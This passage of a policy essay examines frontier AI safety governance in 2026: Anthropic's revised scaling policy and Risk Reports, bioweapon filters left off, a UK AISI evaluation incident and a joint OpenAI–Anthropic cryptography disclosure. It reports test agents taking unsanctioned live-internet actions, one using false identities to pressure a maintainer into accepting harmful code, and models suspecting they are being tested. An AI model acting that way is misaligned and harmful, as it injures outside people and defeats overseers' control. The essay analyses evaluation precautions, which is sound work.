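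Anthropic also needed to test Opus 4 to show that the model didn't require the next level, ASL-4. The forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objects that the company claimed to have ruled this level out without publicly defining it. The criticism is partly fair. Anthropic had described the dangerous capability, substantial help to a moderately resourced state weapons programme, but had left the ASL-4 safeguards largely undefined.

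A regulator could reduce the incentive to test lightly by requiring any company that relies on a "cannot rule out" finding to name the test that would resolve the question, estimate its cost and explain why the company hasn't run it. This requirement would resemble the 1986 American rule on missing information.

#### How Anthropic's approach has changed

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and explained that its models had entered a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Automated AI research presented a similar problem. Anthropic wrote that month that ruling out that its models had reached the threshold required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

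Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that considers capabilities, possible attacks and safeguards together. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) closely resembles a safety case. The report builds its argument about misaligned models from numbered claims, such as that models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and then lists ways those claims could be wrong. Outside experts must review a report in some circumstances, and since April a trust that helps oversee the company has had to approve the company's choice of reviewers. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes the extra transparency but notes that the system still relies largely on what the company reports about itself.

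Anthropic also weakened its commitment to halt development of potentially dangerous models. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* reports that Anthropic will no longer do so if a competitor has already released a similar model. Anthropic said that the ASL-3 measures had been affordable, but that one company might be unable to carry out the measures for higher levels alone. A company may therefore keep a voluntary rule of precaution only until following it becomes expensive. SB 53 would not prevent such a change, since it lets a company rewrite its framework if it publishes a justification.

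By September 2026, the uncertainty concerned a higher threshold. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 states that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, which had been uncertain for Opus 4. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon, and it kept its existing biological safeguards. Uncertainty about a threshold had been enough to trigger stricter safeguards in 2025 but was not in 2026, although the existing safeguards were already broader than those for Opus 4. Mowshowitz doubts that Anthropic's method would detect a sudden jump in capability in advance.

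A precaution also has to be operating to do any good. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological weapons filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, and it revised its February assessment for the worse, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026). A regulator that had read only the safeguards report would have assumed the filters were on.

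### July 2026: when the test itself is the hazard

On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. The institute had been comparing two simulated computer networks in 122 runs of a security challenge, using agents based on seven models. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations.

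In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the person who had to approve it, who refused. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute has found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The share of Mythos 5 runs affected, about a fifth, is not a reliable estimate of how often the model misbehaves, because most of the actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used what earlier ones had left behind. Some of the instructions were also faulty and led agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution, although agents sometimes overstepped when the instructions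 were correct. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's newest models often suspect that they are being tested, which would make results like these even harder to extrapolate.

UK AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, so they didn't break out of a sealed environment. The developers' misuse filters were off so that the test would show the models' full capabilities. Both choices make a cyber test more realistic, and therefore more like an attack. They are also common in frontier testing and close to what the EU Code's rules on elicitation and outside evaluators call for.

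#### What the testers could have done first

UK AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. British employers must review a risk assessment when the work changes significantly. That is the right rule for this mistake, although it covers health and safety and not damage to software.

A proportionate assessment of the test could have been short. Before using a more capable model, staff would have asked what it could reach, whom it could harm, who would be watching and how they would stop it. The obvious precaution was to let the agents connect only to the sites they needed. UK AISI already used such fine-grained controls in all its other evaluations. It is now adding them to this kind of evaluation, along with monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

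Testing in stages would probably have helped as well. If each Mythos 5 run had the same 9 in 43 chance of going wrong, ten runs under live supervision would have revealed the problem about 90 percent of the time (1 − (34/43)^10). The runs influenced one another, so the real chance is less certain, but even a smaller pilot would have been worth trying before more than a hundred runs.

A safety margin here would mean containing an agent as if it could do more than its predecessors had done. Open-ended observation also matters, because the test was designed to measure whether agents could solve a challenge, and the scores alone would have shown nothing unusual. Staff discovered the behaviour through general security monitoring and then by examining the transcripts.

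These measures could make a test understate the danger, because an agent with restricted internet access may perform worse than a real attacker's agent would. UK AISI hopes that precise controls will preserve most of the realism. If they don't, testers will have to weigh what they learn against the risk to outsiders. Mougan and colleagues leave this risk out of their list of the burdens of a test.

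#### Why duties that start at release come too late

None of this required anyone to release a model. The configurations that UK AISI tested were not commercially available. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), neither were those used in the security tests in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that month, and OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have reacted sooner.

The EU Code and SB 53 place their duties on developers, so neither applied to UK AISI's conduct. A duty meant to prevent incidents like these would have to cover outside evaluators and begin well before the Code's full assessment, when someone first gives a capable model with reduced safeguards a way to reach the outside world. UK AISI gets its models under voluntary agreements with developers, according to Country News, so developers could make containment a condition of access until a law imposes such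 a duty.

Assessing the test should not become so burdensome that evaluators run fewer tests. UK AISI found this behaviour, told the people affected and published an account of its own mistakes, and it plans an independent review by METR. If such openness led only to penalties, other evaluators might look less carefully.

### December 2026: a finding too dangerous to publish

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies say the weaknesses don't pose an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies informed the US government and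 plan to move their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027 instead of several years from now.

#### Would a list of hazards have led anyone to look?

The EU Code's list includes large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, and an attack that broke widely used cryptography would surely count. But a company wouldn't know from that heading to search for mathematical flaws. Most of the cyber tests in published assessments look for errors in software, and a program can be free of errors and still use a weak algorithm. A company could have written a dozen scenarios about breaking into networks without considering an attack on the cryptography itself.

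California's definition fits even less well. It covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If a hostile government's mathematicians used a model to find a weakness and then carried out the attack themselves, the attack could fall outside the definition.

By the summer of 2026, however, the hazard was foreseeable. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and found a new attack on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. After that, any developer following the Code's instruction to extrapolate from research trends should have included cryptography among the risks it considered. Before July, a company would have had to rely on open-ended testing by people who knew enough mathematics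 to look for the hazard. OpenAI and Anthropic say they test cryptographic skills to learn what their models can do before release and to give defenders time, and both reasons apply whether or not the hazard fits a legal category.

#### Preparing for a successful test

A proportionate assessment would have included a plan for what to do if the search succeeded: who could see the result, whom to tell, where to store it, and whether staff could keep using the model. The July findings affected no system in use, so Anthropic could publish them. A company can't know beforehand whether its findings will affect a system in use, so it needs the plan before it starts.

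The relevant safety margin is measured in months. Suppose a bank needs 24 months to replace its encryption, and another laboratory could find the same weakness in 12. The bank would be exposed for a year even if it started at once. It would be exposed for longer if the company that first found the weakness completed a full analysis before reporting it.

Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI used staged access for Astra's strongest cyber capabilities. Staged access would not have been enough here, because the dangerous information existed before anyone outside had access to the model. It could still help later, in testing the safeguards that both companies are strengthening to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. A few trusted specialists could try to get the known result out of the protected model. This would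 be an unusually good test, since the testers already know that the weakness exists and what a correct answer looks like.

The National Security Agency asked the companies to take a stronger precaution and suspend their cryptography research, according to a New York Times report cited in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower request, under which small, defined teams would continue the work in close coordination with the agency. The companies appear to be continuing the research, and their statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

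The narrower version seems more proportionate. Each additional person who knows the method makes a leak more likely, so limiting how many people know it is useful. A complete halt would leave the existing weaknesses in place and prevent the companies from learning whether their next models could find others.

#### What can go in the record

The companies disclosed that the weaknesses exist, which standards remain safe and what organisations should do. They withheld their methods, the exact dates of discovery and the names of the algorithms. Secrecy about the methods is easy to defend, but without the dates, outsiders can't check the claim that the companies reported the weaknesses "promptly".

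The legal duties to publish would not have helped, because they apply only when a company releases a model. If one of these models later goes on sale in Europe, national security law might require the company to remove the finding, its most important result, from the Model Report it sends to the AI Office. The American rule on missing information doesn't address this situation either, because it concerns facts that an agency can't obtain, and these companies have the facts.

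Someone outside the company can still verify a result it keeps secret. Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, has described the discovery as new and valid. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's comments on the July findings, explains that a complete and practical attack is easy to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers secret keys. A company could convince sceptics without sharing the code by letting them supply the keys and then returning the answers. Attacks that only make a cipher somewhat easier to break are much harder to verify. A computer-checked proof can help, but experts still have to confirm that it proves the right statement.

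The companies could also write a full record now, including the dates, and publish only its cryptographic hash, a short code that anyone can calculate from the document and that changes if any word does. When the record became safe to release, readers could use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered it. The companies would have to choose a hash function that their own discovery had not weakened.
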